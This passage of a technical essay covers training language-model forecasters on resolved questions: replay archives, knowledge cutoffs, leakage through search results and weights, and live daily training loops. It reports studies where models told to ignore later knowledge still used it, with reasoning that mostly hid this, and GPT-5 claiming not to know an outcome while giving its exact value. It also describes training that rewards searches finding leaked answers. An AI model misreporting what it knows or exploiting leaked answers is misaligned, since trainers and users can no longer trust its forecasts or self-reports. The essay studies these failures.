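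Model weights take up more space than anything except the archive. A model with 106 billion parameters occupies about 212 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 90 daily snapshots would need about 19 terabytes. Weekly snapshots would need less than 3 terabytes, but some forecasts would have to start from a model several days older than the one that made them.

If only the documents that the March model retrieved are saved, and that model used only query A, the record has no results for the trained model when it learns to try query B. Training would then improve the model's judgement of old search results without teaching it to search, much like OpenForecaster's training on fixed passages.

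### Archives that anyone can replay

Three research groups have built public versions of the wider archive. In each, a model searches documents from before a chosen date and gives probabilities for events that have since resolved.

| | Forecast-Dojo | FutureSim | HINDCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved evidence | 18.8 million news articles, March 2025 to May 2026 | 7.4 million news articles, January 2023 to March 2026 | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, January 2024 to January 2026 |
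| Questions | 1,568 Polymarket events | 330 questions written from Al Jazeera articles | 216 yes/no Polymarket markets |
| Forecast dates | Three to ten fixed dates for most events | Any days the agent chooses over three months | One date per market, at the latest the day before it closes |
| When the model sees an outcome | Never | On the resolution date | Never |

Forecast-Dojo is the only one of these with separate training and test periods. The number of forecast dates grows with the square root of an event's length, so a 90-day question gets nine. The selection favours days when the market price moved or a lot of news appeared. All 12 models that Ye, Wang and colleagues tested had lower Brier scores with search than without it. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.698 to 0.564.

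They also divided each event into three equal stages. With search, the average score improved from 0.670 in the earliest stage to 0.606 in the latest. Without search, it stayed near 0.769 throughout. The market's score improved far more over the same dates, from 0.597 to 0.438. This may be because the traders had information that the archive lacks, or because the models make poor use of new evidence, which training could improve.

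FutureSim replays the resolution delay as well as the news. An agent moves forward one day at a time from 24 December 2025 and sees each outcome only when the simulation reaches its resolution date. GPT-5.5 had the best final accuracy, at 24.8%, but reached only 17.9% when it received no new articles after the first day. When Goel and colleagues asked it about each question separately, one day before resolution, its accuracy was 31.2% with access to the same articles as in the full simulation. Following many questions for three months therefore made it less accurate than the evidence allowed.

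In a further test, Goel and colleagues started every agent with the weakest agent's forecasts. None recovered enough to match the score for making no forecast, even though the agents could see their scores as questions resolved. Their weights were fixed, so they could change only their notes and forecasts. The researchers suggest training on the outcomes as they arrive, which would let trainers study a three-month delay without waiting three months.

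HINDCAST uses Reddit because monthly archive files preserve posts as they first appeared, whereas web pages change. Access to the archive lowered the Brier score for eight of nine small and medium-sized models, with the largest drop for Qwen3-32B, from 0.234 to 0.179. The archive corrected more answers than it spoiled on sports, but did the reverse on entertainment, mainly on questions about whether a song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't, and models without search usually predicted that. Models with search found posts from enthusiastic fans and raised their forecasts.

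A replay can therefore reproduce the past accurately and still give the model misleading evidence. Training might teach a model to discount the fans' enthusiasm, but HINDCAST only tests models.

Questions need to be chosen more carefully for training a model than for comparing models. HINDCAST drew its markets from a pool in which 83% had resolved no, but selected 106 that resolved yes and 110 that resolved no. This stops a model from doing well by always saying no. But on this balanced set, a forecaster who always answered 0.17, the pool's yes rate, would get a Brier score of 0.35, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. A model trained on the set would therefore learn to assign yes far too high a probability. The program that selected the markets also had access to each outcome and looked for earlier posts that supported it, which probably makes searching look more useful than it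 would be on new questions.

Forecast-Dojo has a similar weakness. It excludes events where the market had already given the actual outcome a near-certain probability. As described, this filter removes events where a confident market was right but keeps those where it was wrong. If 100 events were priced at 0.97 and 97 resolved as expected, removing those 97 would leave only the three upsets, and a model trained on them would learn that near-certain outcomes don't happen. The description doesn't include the threshold or the number of events removed, so the size of the bias is unclear.

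### Passing the learning to a newer model

Suppose the trainers have a March snapshot that forecasts well after training on the spring's outcomes, and a newer model with data to the end of June. The safest way to improve the newer model is to repeat the recipe on it with questions that resolve after June. The trainers reuse the code, the settings and what they learned about what worked, but nothing from the old weights. AlphaBet shows that such a recipe can work on GLM-4.5-Air, but not how much a stronger model would gain from it.

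The trainers must also wait for new questions to resolve, and the first to do so will have short horizons. By 30 September, 92 days after the cutoff, a seven-day forecast with a known outcome could have been made on any of 85 days, but a 90-day forecast on only two. A newer model would therefore be trained in the autumn mostly on questions that resolve quickly.

**Distillation** trains the newer model without waiting for outcomes, by fine-tuning it to reproduce the old model's searches, reasoning and probabilities. Even if the newer model's training data includes the outcome, fine-tuning doesn't reward the model for recalling it, because the old model's text contains only information available in March.

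Forecast-Dojo provides the closest evidence. It trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on rollouts from a 235-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's Brier score on later events improved from 0.924 to 0.749, and its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.8%. Its starting score was much worse than the 0.771 that comes from spreading the probability evenly over the options. After training, it also made 3.7 tool calls per forecast, up from 1.4. Much of the gain may therefore have come from basic habits, such as searching before answering. The two models belong to the same generation, so the experiment doesn't show whether an older model can teach a newer and perhaps better one.

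It is better to pick a teacher with a good average score over many questions and copy all of its rollouts than to copy only the best-scoring rollout on each question. In mathematics, trainers can keep only the correct answers, but which forecast scores best depends on whether the event occurs. With the earlier forecasts of 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60 and a true chance of 0.30, trainers who keep the best-scoring forecast will keep 0.60 when the event occurs and 0.10 when it doesn't, and never 0.30. A newer model can't predict which case applies, so it would learn to give 0.60 about 30% of the time and 0.10 otherwise. Its average squared distance from the true chance would be 0.055, compared with 0.035 if it had copied all four equally often.

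**Adding the weight difference** requires no rollouts from the newer model. The trainers subtract the March snapshot's weights from those of its trained version, which isolates what training changed, and add the result to the newer model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} + (\theta_{\text{March, trained}} - \theta_{\text{March}})$$

*Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains why the weights subtracted must be the exact ones from which reinforcement learning began. Subtracting the newer model's weights instead would also capture every difference between the two models before training, and adding those differences to the newer model would partly turn it back into the old one.

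*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) reports substantial gains from moving such differences between model versions, including on tasks in particular languages. The method worked best when the two versions were linearly connected, meaning roughly that a blend of their weights still works well. This is more likely if the developer made the newer model by continuing to train the older one.

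If the developer started again from scratch, weights in the same position in the two models may have different functions. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) tries to solve this by filtering the difference with the receiving model's gradients. When the models' layers have different widths, the difference no longer fits the receiving model's weights, so *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) tries to reproduce the update's effect on the model's internal representations instead. None of these methods seems to have been tested on a forecaster.

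**Applying an old gradient** is a fourth option. The trainers load the March weights, use the outcome to calculate an update for them, and apply that update to the current weights. The update is correct for the March model and avoids the noise that importance ratios add, but it may be wrong for the current model.

Agarwal and Duchi (2011), in *Distributed Delayed Stochastic Optimization*, analysed this method for groups of computers that send their gradients late. They assume that the gradient changes smoothly, by at most $L$ times the distance that the weights have moved. If each of the $\tau$ intervening updates has a learning rate of at most $\alpha$ and a gradient no larger than $G$, the error in the old gradient is at most

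$$L \alpha \tau G$$

As the learning rate falls during training, so does this error. Agarwal and Duchi conclude that the penalty from delay eventually becomes negligible. If we set the other constants to 1 and leave out smaller terms, their bound on the remaining error after $T$ updates is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\tau^2}{T}$$

The left-hand term comes from random variation in the data and would be there even without delay. The delay term falls faster but starts far higher, so it takes $\tau^4$ updates to reach the same size. That is 10,000 updates with a lag of 10, and about 656 billion with a lag of 900, which would take 180 million years at ten updates a day. Real constants would change these figures, and a bound can be much too pessimistic, but knowing that the delay term eventually becomes the smaller one is little help to a forecaster.

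The proof also assumes a convex problem, in which every local minimum is a global one, and training a language model is not convex. Without smoothness, the bound grows with the square root of the delay, so a lag of 900 multiplies it by 30. Using old gradients is therefore most plausible for small lags within one training run. When the newer model is a separate one, old gradients have the same difficulty as weight differences, and no forecasting experiment appears to have tested them either.

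### Learning what happened

All of these methods except repeating the recipe start from a model that has trained on the spring's outcomes, and that model may have learned some of the outcomes themselves. This worry came up in the comments on *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, a September 2024 post by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters. A commenter suggested training a large model on text from before 2014, having it forecast the following decade, and training it on the scores. Lawrence Phillips of FutureSearch replied that the updates would probably partly improve the model's judgement and partly teach it what had happened. The commenter agreed but thought any general skill the model picked up would still be valuable.

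A snapshot is free of later knowledge only until its first update. Suppose the bill passed, and the trainers update the March model on its 1 March forecast. If the model then forecasts the same bill as of 1 April, it may give a higher probability partly because the first update rewarded a high probability. AlphaBet's training used about four dates per event, so this could happen there. Forecasts on related questions, such as whether the small coalition party will stay in government, could improve in the same way. One small update is unlikely to make the model memorize a fact, but repeated training on the same questions makes this more likely.

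Testing on later events does not separate forecasting skill from knowledge of the training outcomes, because a forecaster can legitimately use those outcomes by the time of the test. For example, a forecaster in June should know that a bill passed in May. The GLM-4.5-Air model that Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained kept part of its lead without any articles. Better forecasting habits could explain this, but so could facts the model learned from the outcomes of the seven months before the test.

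*Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) proposes adding new facts to a model separately from the skill of using them. The facts come from ordinary training on documents, and the skill comes from a weight difference produced by reinforcement learning. The paper reports that the combination made a model better at answering questions about the new material. A forecaster's weight difference, though, would also contain any facts that the rewards had taught.

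Trainers could measure how much of a model's improvement comes from memorising outcomes by setting aside some questions from the training period. They would test the model on these and on the training questions, without search, before and after training. Suppose its Brier score starts at 0.20 on both sets and falls to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.17 on the others. The improvement of 0.03 carried over to the questions set aside, and the further 0.05 on the training questions came from remembering their outcomes. The two sets should not share events, or the answer to a training question might reveal the answer to one set aside.

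Some of the 0.03 could still come from general knowledge of the period, such as which party was gaining support. To check this, the trainers could give the untrained model a written list of the training outcomes and test it on later questions. If the list alone produced most of the trained model's gain, the training had mostly taught it recent history, which a search engine could have supplied more easily. They could also test both versions on subjects far from the training questions, where better judgement should still help but the list should help little.

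## Training on historical questions under a knowledge cutoff

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained OpenForecaster on historical questions because live ones give feedback too slowly. But the outcomes of historical questions are already public, so they can leak into a rollout through the model's weights, if its training data included them, or through a search result or the question itself.

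### Four devices

Trainers have four ways to impose an earlier knowledge cutoff on a model. The last three create a simulated cutoff, meaning they try to make the model forecast as if that date were the present.

| Device | Later facts in the weights | Later facts in search results |
|---|---|---|
| A model whose training data really ended before the event | Blocks them | Does not block them |
| An instruction to ignore later knowledge | Leaves them usable | Does not block them |
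| Search restricted by date | Does not block them | Blocks them with a fixed archive, but often not with a live search engine |
| A model pretrained only on dated text | Blocks them if the dates are right | Does not block them |

Answers can leak to a forecaster through its pretraining data or its search results. No single safeguard blocks both, so a forecaster that searches needs at least two. Relying on a model's actual training cutoff also limits questions to events after that date. Pretraining a model only on text from before a chosen date would let trainers use questions about decades of past elections, wars and budgets.

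A genuine cutoff is useful only if the trainers know its date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' stated cutoffs with their models' knowledge. Its benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated facts about US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. A model picks each answer from three or four options, and the scoring gives no advantage for repeating last month's value. Random guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

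On the benchmark, GPT-5's measured cutoff was the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. A stated cutoff later than the measured one is safe for forecasting, because it only makes trainers discard questions they could have used. But the benchmark tests recall of precise numbers, and a model that can't give a monthly exchange rate may still be able to name the winner of an election.

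Qian and colleagues also tested three families of models pretrained only on dated text, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models scored between 25% and 30% both before and after their cutoffs. They knew almost none of the tested facts, even those from before their cutoffs, so the benchmark could not confirm that the cutoffs held. Dated text from the web can also contain later information. A page that first appeared in 2017 may include facts added in 2023, and a model pretrained on the page would learn them.

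### Telling the model to forget

Instructing a model to ignore what it learned after a given date is free and works with any model, so it would be the most convenient method if it were reliable. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with nine models and about 470 yes/no questions from tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus. About 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff, and the rest resolved after every model's cutoff. The models were instructed to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If they could do so, they would forecast both sets equally well.

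Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. The researchers suggest that heavy news coverage makes knowledge of political events harder to suppress.

Two checks suggest that the older questions were not simply easier. Human forecasters on Metaculus had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, using only forecasts from each question's first two weeks. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could have known.

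A trainer who screened the models' reasoning for forbidden facts would have passed nearly all of it and missed the problem. The three models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length had a remaining gap of 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other six. Three models are too few to show that reinforcement learning caused the difference, and these three may simply remember more. When Li, Wang and colleagues also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the three models' gap rose to 0.097, yet 98.8% of their reasoning contained no explicit reference to later events.

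FinDendro shows the same thing more directly, because each answer includes a claim about whether the model already knew the fact. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume it was the end of the month before each fact, the share of answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while accuracy went from 76% to 75%. In one case, GPT-5 was asked to predict Intel's closing share price for January 2021 as of 31 December 2020, and it chose the option that denied knowing the outcome but gave the exact price, $55.51.

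Trainers can't solve this by keeping only the questions whose answers a model labels as unknown to it. Without any declared date, GPT-5 was right on 61% of the facts it labeled this way.

### Searching the past with a live search engine

Search engines let users restrict results to pages from before a given date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well this works. They used Google to collect about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. A language model then graded each page for information from after that day.

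| At least one page contains | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major information from after the cutoff | 71% of questions | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

The leaks had several causes:

- Somebody had updated the page. A missile-launch tracker from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- The article was old, but the links beside it were new. A 2016 article appeared next to a headline about a launch in December 2023.
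- The page gave a wrong date. One that claimed a last update in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- The page was complete enough for an omission to be informative. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 listed no war, which answered a question about whether one would start by 2024.

To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues gave the pages to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for 93 questions from 2025 that had at least one page revealing the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, barely better at 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. A search-based forecaster tested on these questions could therefore appear to have excellent judgement because it had read the answers.

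These figures overstate the risk to a single forecast, because few forecasters read 100 pages and the 93 questions all had a known leak. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, although its grades matched human grades on 76% of a sample, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. Recent questions leak less because their pages have had less time to change. About 46% of the pages for 2021 questions contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

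A fixed archive avoids most of these problems. Chandak and colleagues used the news collection of Common Crawl, a non-profit that saves copies of web pages, and so did Ye, Zhang and colleagues. The collection's monthly files do not change once they are made. The ranking program must also be independent of later events, because a live search engine may put an old article first for reasons that only became clear afterwards.

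### Why a leak does more harm in training

Suppose that 5% of rollouts find a page that reveals the outcome, and that every question has a 0.30 chance of resolving yes. If the reward is the negative Brier score, a forecast of 0.30 made without the page earns −0.21 on average, and a forecast made with it earns almost 0. In a test, the leak would improve the average Brier score by 0.05 × 0.21, or about 0.01. A tester who discovers the leak can drop the affected questions and recalculate the score.

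Now suppose that trainers use the same questions with 16 rollouts each. The chance that at least one rollout in a group finds the answer is

$$1 - 0.95^{16} = 0.56$$

so more than half of the groups contain a leak. As with a recalled outcome, the update reinforces the search that found the answer and discourages the honest forecasts in the same group. The next batch will contain more such searches, and the trainers can't undo this by dropping questions afterwards.

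Correcting a forecast from 0.40 to 0.30 through better judgement improves the expected reward by only 0.01, while finding a leaked answer improves it by 0.21. A leak on one question in 20 can therefore affect the model's weights as much as an error of 0.1 on every question.

Training on leaked information can also make a model forecast badly once the leaks are gone. When a training timeline runs past the resolution date, an event missing from it didn't happen, so the model learns to answer 0.02 when it finds no mention of the event. Timelines for live questions can't include future events, so the model would answer 0.02 every time. If 30% of the events then occurred, its Brier score would be 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 0.5 to everything.

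Chandak and colleagues provide direct evidence that leaks in the questions themselves can cause such harm. They had a language model write questions from news articles that reported the outcomes. The model was told not to reveal the answers, but more than 40% of the questions left after a first round of selection contained them. Training Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions made its forecasts on later questions worse, whereas training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed improved them. The forecasts improved even more with 10,000 questions that had passed the full set of filters, which also removed ambiguous questions.

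Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues avoided this kind of leak by generating questions only from articles published before the forecast date, so the wording couldn't contain the answer. A separate model looked up the outcomes later, and they had to discard any questions it couldn't resolve with confidence.

### When one outcome reveals another

Training on historical questions teaches a model about later events, even if its cutoff is genuine and its archive is clean. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes leaks between related questions. Training in date order reduces these leaks, but eliminates them only if the questions don't overlap in time.

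Suppose the training set has two questions about a bill. The first, dated 1 March, is whether parliament will pass it by 30 May. The second, dated 1 April, is whether a committee will approve it on 12 April. Training on either question first may give the model information from after the other question's date. The committee's approval could influence the model's 1 March forecast of whether the bill will pass, and the bill's passage could influence its forecast of the committee's vote.

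To remove the leak, the trainers would have to run everything in date order. The model would forecast the bill as of 1 March and the committee's vote as of 1 April, and the trainers would hold back each reward until the simulated date reached the resolution date. This doesn't require a real 90-day wait, but it brings back policy lag. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues had 5,120 questions spread over seven months, or about 24 a day, and used 32 per update. If each question took 30 days to resolve, about 720 would be waiting at any time, and the lag would be about 22 updates. This is far less than the 900 updates estimated for a live forecaster, and several of the corrections for old rollouts have worked at greater lags.

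Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained their model on each question only once, in chronological order. They report that further passes led to severe overfitting, because the model had already learned how the events turned out.

Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in order of resolution date and in random order. This suggests that leaks between questions did little harm in their data, perhaps because each of their 52,000 questions came from a different article. But both orders contained the leak, which weakens the comparison. The model was given news only up to a month before each question resolved, so even in date order it had just trained on the outcomes of the month it was predicting.

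### What the training runs achieved

Five projects have trained models on the outcomes of historical questions and reported clear gains.

| Project | Model | Training questions | Reward | Test questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel, Franklin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | Brier | 1,265 from Polymarket | Brier 0.215 to 0.190 |
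| Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 5,120, July 2024 to January 2025 | Log score | 293 from Metaculus, from February 2025 | Brier 0.247 to 0.179 |
| Mantic | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000, August 2024 to December 2025 | Brier | Metaculus tournament, April to June 2025 | Metaculus score 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better) |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 52,000, January 2024 to April 2025 | Accuracy plus Brier | 302 from news, May to August 2025 | Better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b |
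| Ye, Zhang and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events, August 2025 to February 2026 | Brier | 230 events, March to May 2026 | Brier 0.731 to 0.626 (scale of 0 to 2) |

The results can't be ranked against each other, because the questions and scales differ. They also vary in how well they rule out leaks.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues set every forecast date in their test after the last training question had resolved, so the training outcomes were legitimate background knowledge. They took news headlines from a search service with a date limit, and used OpenAI's o3 to find and exclude test questions whose headlines contained information from after the forecast date. They describe this check only for the test set, so some training prompts may have contained leaks.

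The model scored 0.190 with seven forecasts averaged per question. That was better than OpenAI's o1, at 0.202, but worse than Polymarket's prices, at 0.151 (lower is better). The model was trained with ReMax, an algorithm similar to GRPO. A version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation did almost as well, at 0.192. In an earlier run with 10,000 questions, GRPO put 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it.

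Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues report a larger improvement, but the cutoff is less certain. They state that all their training events resolved after Qwen3-32B's knowledge cutoff. According to Chandak and colleagues, Qwen3 has no official cutoff, and asking the models for one usually produces October 2023 or June 2024. The weights came out in April 2025, after all the training forecasts and two months after the start of the test period. The model's original training data could therefore include some of the outcomes in both the training and test sets.

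The untrained model scored 0.247, about what it would get by always answering 0.5, so it was not making good use of any outcomes it knew. Training could have taught it to use them. Scoring the test questions that resolved after April 2025 separately would show whether the improvement holds when the model cannot recall the outcomes. The improvement was smaller, from 0.243 to 0.198, on 500 further test questions that the researchers generated themselves.

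Mantic's model has a clearer cutoff, which came before both the training and the test questions. Its Metaculus score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a rescaled log score where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from 0.65 to 0.69. Learning how rarely questions resolve yes can't explain the result, because always answering 18.8%, the previous tournament's yes rate, earns only 22.3.

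Mantic's training questions continue for six months after the test tournament, so training could expose the model to test answers. Suppose a training question from September asks whether a new government will pass its budget. The research summary in the prompt would name the party that won the election in May, the model would repeat this in its reasoning, and the training update could reinforce it. A test question from April about the same election would then be easier. In its post for Thinking Machines, Mantic describes the test questions as unseen but doesn't mention removing related training questions. The frontier models that Mantic's model narrowly beat had knowledge cutoffs before the tournament and weren't trained on these questions. Retraining on only the questions that resolved before April 2025 would show how much this matters.

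In OpenForecaster, by contrast, the test period began after the release of Qwen3, so the model can't have memorised the test outcomes. The training questions resolved before the release, so it may have recalled some of those outcomes. The model, Qwen3-8B, scored only 36% in FinDendro, which suggests that it recalls little. The test questions also came from different news outlets than the training questions, so the model is less likely to have merely learned one newspaper's habits.

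Its questions are open-ended, so the model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer, $c$. The reward is $1-(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $-c^2$ if it is wrong. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, given with 10% confidence, earns only 0.01 on average, so the model has little incentive to guess. With this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Adding one point for a correct answer raises the average reward for the same guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point does not depend on $c$, so the model still maximizes its average reward by reporting its true confidence in the answer it gives.

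### A run that failed

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, also trained models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on resolved questions. The questions came from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, and all dated from after the models' cutoffs. To keep later facts out, Levy used a tool that showed the models Wikipedia articles as they stood on the forecast date. The models ended up answering 50% to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25.

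Levy attributes the problem to chance in individual outcomes and tested this explanation on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the model's reward depended on how close it came to the correct answer. In the other, the program drew a yes or no at random, using the correct answer as the percentage chance of a yes, and rewarded the model based on that result. After training on 512 examples, the model got about 75% of the answers right in the first version and 65% in the second. A model rewarded only for using the correct format got about 67.5%, so training on the random outcomes was worse than rewarding format alone.

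This is not surprising with only 512 outcomes, because distinguishing a forecast of 0.78 from one of 0.80 takes thousands. The projects that succeeded had more outcomes or, in AlphaBet's case, several forecast dates for each outcome. Levy also divided advantages by the standard deviation and now regrets it. But doing so normally pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1, so it doesn't obviously explain why Levy's settled at 50%.

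Levy had more success with current market prices as the target. After training on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched the prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, with an average score of −0.415 compared with Claude's −0.62 (closer to zero is better). This shows that a small model can learn to agree with a market, but not that it predicts outcomes well. The test questions came from the same period as the training questions. Levy later found that 8 of the 1,024 research summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it, and calculated that this could account for only a small part of the difference in scores.

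### How far the precautions go

People who train on historical questions can answer most of these objections by using a genuine cutoff, an offline news archive and a test period later than all the training outcomes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues did all three when they trained GLM-4.5-Air. Its Brier score on FutureX questions from the same test months also improved, from 0.612 to 0.528.

A model that learned from leaks in training to look for answers in its memory or in updated pages would find none in a later test without leaks, so the habit could only lower its score. The gains of OpenForecaster and AlphaBet on such tests are therefore hard to attribute to leaks, which may have made the gains smaller. Some of the improvement may still come from knowledge of recent events that the models picked up from the training outcomes.

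These precautions rule out most of the questions trainers could use. Ye, Zhang and colleagues used only events after the model's release, which gave them 1,028 events from seven months, while Chandak and colleagues also used earlier events and had 52,000 questions. The rule accounts for only part of the difference, because prediction markets also supply fewer questions than newspapers do. Under this rule, a new model has no historical questions on the day it comes out. Trainers can instead use events from the months between the developer's stated cutoff and the release, which is reasonable if a test like FinDendro supports the cutoff date. Otherwise they must wait for new events to resolve, and could have the model forecast those events live in the meantime.

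## Training on live questions

When nobody knows the outcome of a question yet, the model can't have memorised it or find it by searching. Trainers who use live questions can therefore let the model search today's web without simulating a cutoff, but they have to wait for the outcomes. Han and colleagues' FutureWorld system keeps the wait short by using only questions that should resolve the next day.

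### FutureWorld's daily loop

Each day, FutureWorld collects candidate events from 72 websites and turns them into yes/no questions, mostly with fixed templates. One question asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes questions that are trivial, unsafe or impossible to settle objectively, which leaves about 2,050. A further step balances the subjects, thins out similar questions and keeps 500. The loop then has three steps:

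1. At 20:00, the model makes four rollouts for each question. It must search Google at least once before it gives a probability, and the system saves the whole rollout to disk.
2. At 20:30 the next day, a program looks up the outcomes, mostly on the websites that supplied the questions, and attaches the negative Brier score to each stored rollout.
3. GRPO updates the model on the completed rollouts in batches of 32, using each rollout once, and saves a checkpoint.

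The half-hour between 20:00 and 20:30 makes the rollouts older than one might expect. Here are the first three evenings of a run that starts on a Monday:

| Time | What happens | Model version |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 20:00 | Rollouts for Monday's questions | 0 |
| Tuesday 20:00 | Rollouts for Tuesday's questions | 0 |
| Tuesday 20:30 | Training on Monday's rollouts | 0 becomes 1 |
| Wednesday 20:00 | Rollouts for Wednesday's questions | 1 |
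| Wednesday 20:30 | Training on Tuesday's rollouts, made by version 0 | 1 becomes 2 |

Monday's rollouts have no lag when training starts on them. Each later day's rollouts come from a model that is one daily round behind. A round has about ten updates, so the first rollouts used in it are about ten updates old and the last are about 19 updates old. If each update uses 32 rollouts instead of 32 questions, the range is about 40 to 79 updates.

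Han and colleagues describe no correction for this lag. Their software extends verl-tool, which builds on verl, the library in which Pan's correction silently did nothing. A correction added to their software could fail the same way unless the system saves the token probabilities with each rollout.

The lag probably did little damage, because the run had only about 80 updates and a small learning rate of one millionth. When Li, Ling and colleagues trained on mathematics with rollouts up to eight updates old, progress was slower at first but training did not break down. Trainers could remove the lag by finishing the update before starting the evening's rollouts, though they would then ask the questions a little later.

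### Eight days of training

Han and colleagues trained three open-weight models this way for eight days: Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They then had every daily checkpoint forecast the same day's questions. Accuracy generally rose from checkpoint to checkpoint, while the Brier score and the expected calibration error fell. Han and colleagues report these results only as curves with 95% confidence intervals, so the gains are hard to compare in size with those from historical training. The final checkpoints also beat the original models in most subject areas.

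Testing all the checkpoints on the same questions was a good choice because it rules out easier questions as the cause of the upward trend. But the test covered only one day. If it started with the usual 500 questions and the usual share was dropped, about 322 counted, and an accuracy near 70% would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. Comparisons between checkpoints are more precise than this because the questions are the same, but less precise to the extent that the questions depend on each other. For example, if several questions cover different temperature ranges in Dallas, at most one can resolve yes.

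Scores also vary from day to day. Han and colleagues ran six frontier models for four days on a separate, harder set of daily questions, and all six scored much worse on the third day. They attribute such drops to changes in the mix of questions, since markets and public offices close on some days and sports events cluster on weekends.

A model could also have made these gains without getting better at weighing evidence, for example by no longer making formatting mistakes. In the test, an answer without a valid probability received the Brier score of a 0.5 forecast, so a model that learned to finish its answers properly would usually score better. Formatting clearly mattered in a second test, where most of the trained models did much better than the untrained ones on question formats not seen in training. The untrained Qwen2.5-3B scored zero there, and the researchers read its outputs and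 found that nearly all of them broke the formatting rules. They had also asked GPT-5.5 to pick relatively simple questions for this test, because differences were harder to see on difficult ones.

The other way is to learn how often each template resolves yes. If a website divides tomorrow's temperature in Dallas into ten ranges, one question in ten resolves yes. Always answering 0.10 earns a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.50. A model could learn this in a few days without reading a weather report. This is real knowledge and the reward should encourage it, but a table of past yes rates would provide it more easily. Such a table would be a useful baseline for any live training run that uses templates.

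The calibration result is a little surprising. Han and colleagues say GRPO normalises rewards within each group, which usually means dividing by the standard deviation, and this division pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1. The models may have started so poorly calibrated that any training on outcomes helped, or 80 updates may have been too few for this effect to show.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B for four days on different numbers of daily questions, and it generally did better with more. At a fixed batch size, more questions also mean more updates, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of extra outcomes from the value of extra training.

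A model with live search can find the current odds on prediction markets and betting sites, and Han and colleagues discuss the advantage that this may give. Looking up the odds is fair, since they were public when the model made its forecast. But they are often the best evidence available, so training will reward the model for finding them. If the model learns to copy them, that skill won't help on questions without a market. Trainers could block those sites during training, or at least report scores separately for questions with and without a market.

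### Questions that don't resolve on time

More than a third of FutureWorld's questions had no outcome at 20:30, because some websites, especially those with government data, publish late, and organisers postpone or cancel some events. When the program checked again the next evening, 20% of the questions still had no outcome.

FutureWorld discards questions that have no outcome by the first check, along with about 700 finished rollouts a day. Han and colleagues acknowledge the waste and leave a better method to future work. A simple method would be to train immediately on the outcomes available at the first check and add the late ones the next evening. This would raise the number of usable questions from about 322 to 400 a day, and the 78 late questions would have a lag of two rounds instead of one.

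Discarding questions can also bias the forecasts. Suppose the questions ask whether a committee will approve a bill on a given Tuesday. If committees postpone 20% of these votes and approve 75% of the bills they do vote on, the true approval rate on the day is 60%. But if the source publishes nothing when a committee postpones a vote, the program finds no outcome and drops the question, and the model learns to predict 75%. Late publication does less harm as long as a website takes no longer to publish a no than a yes, because it then only reduces the share of questions from slow websites.

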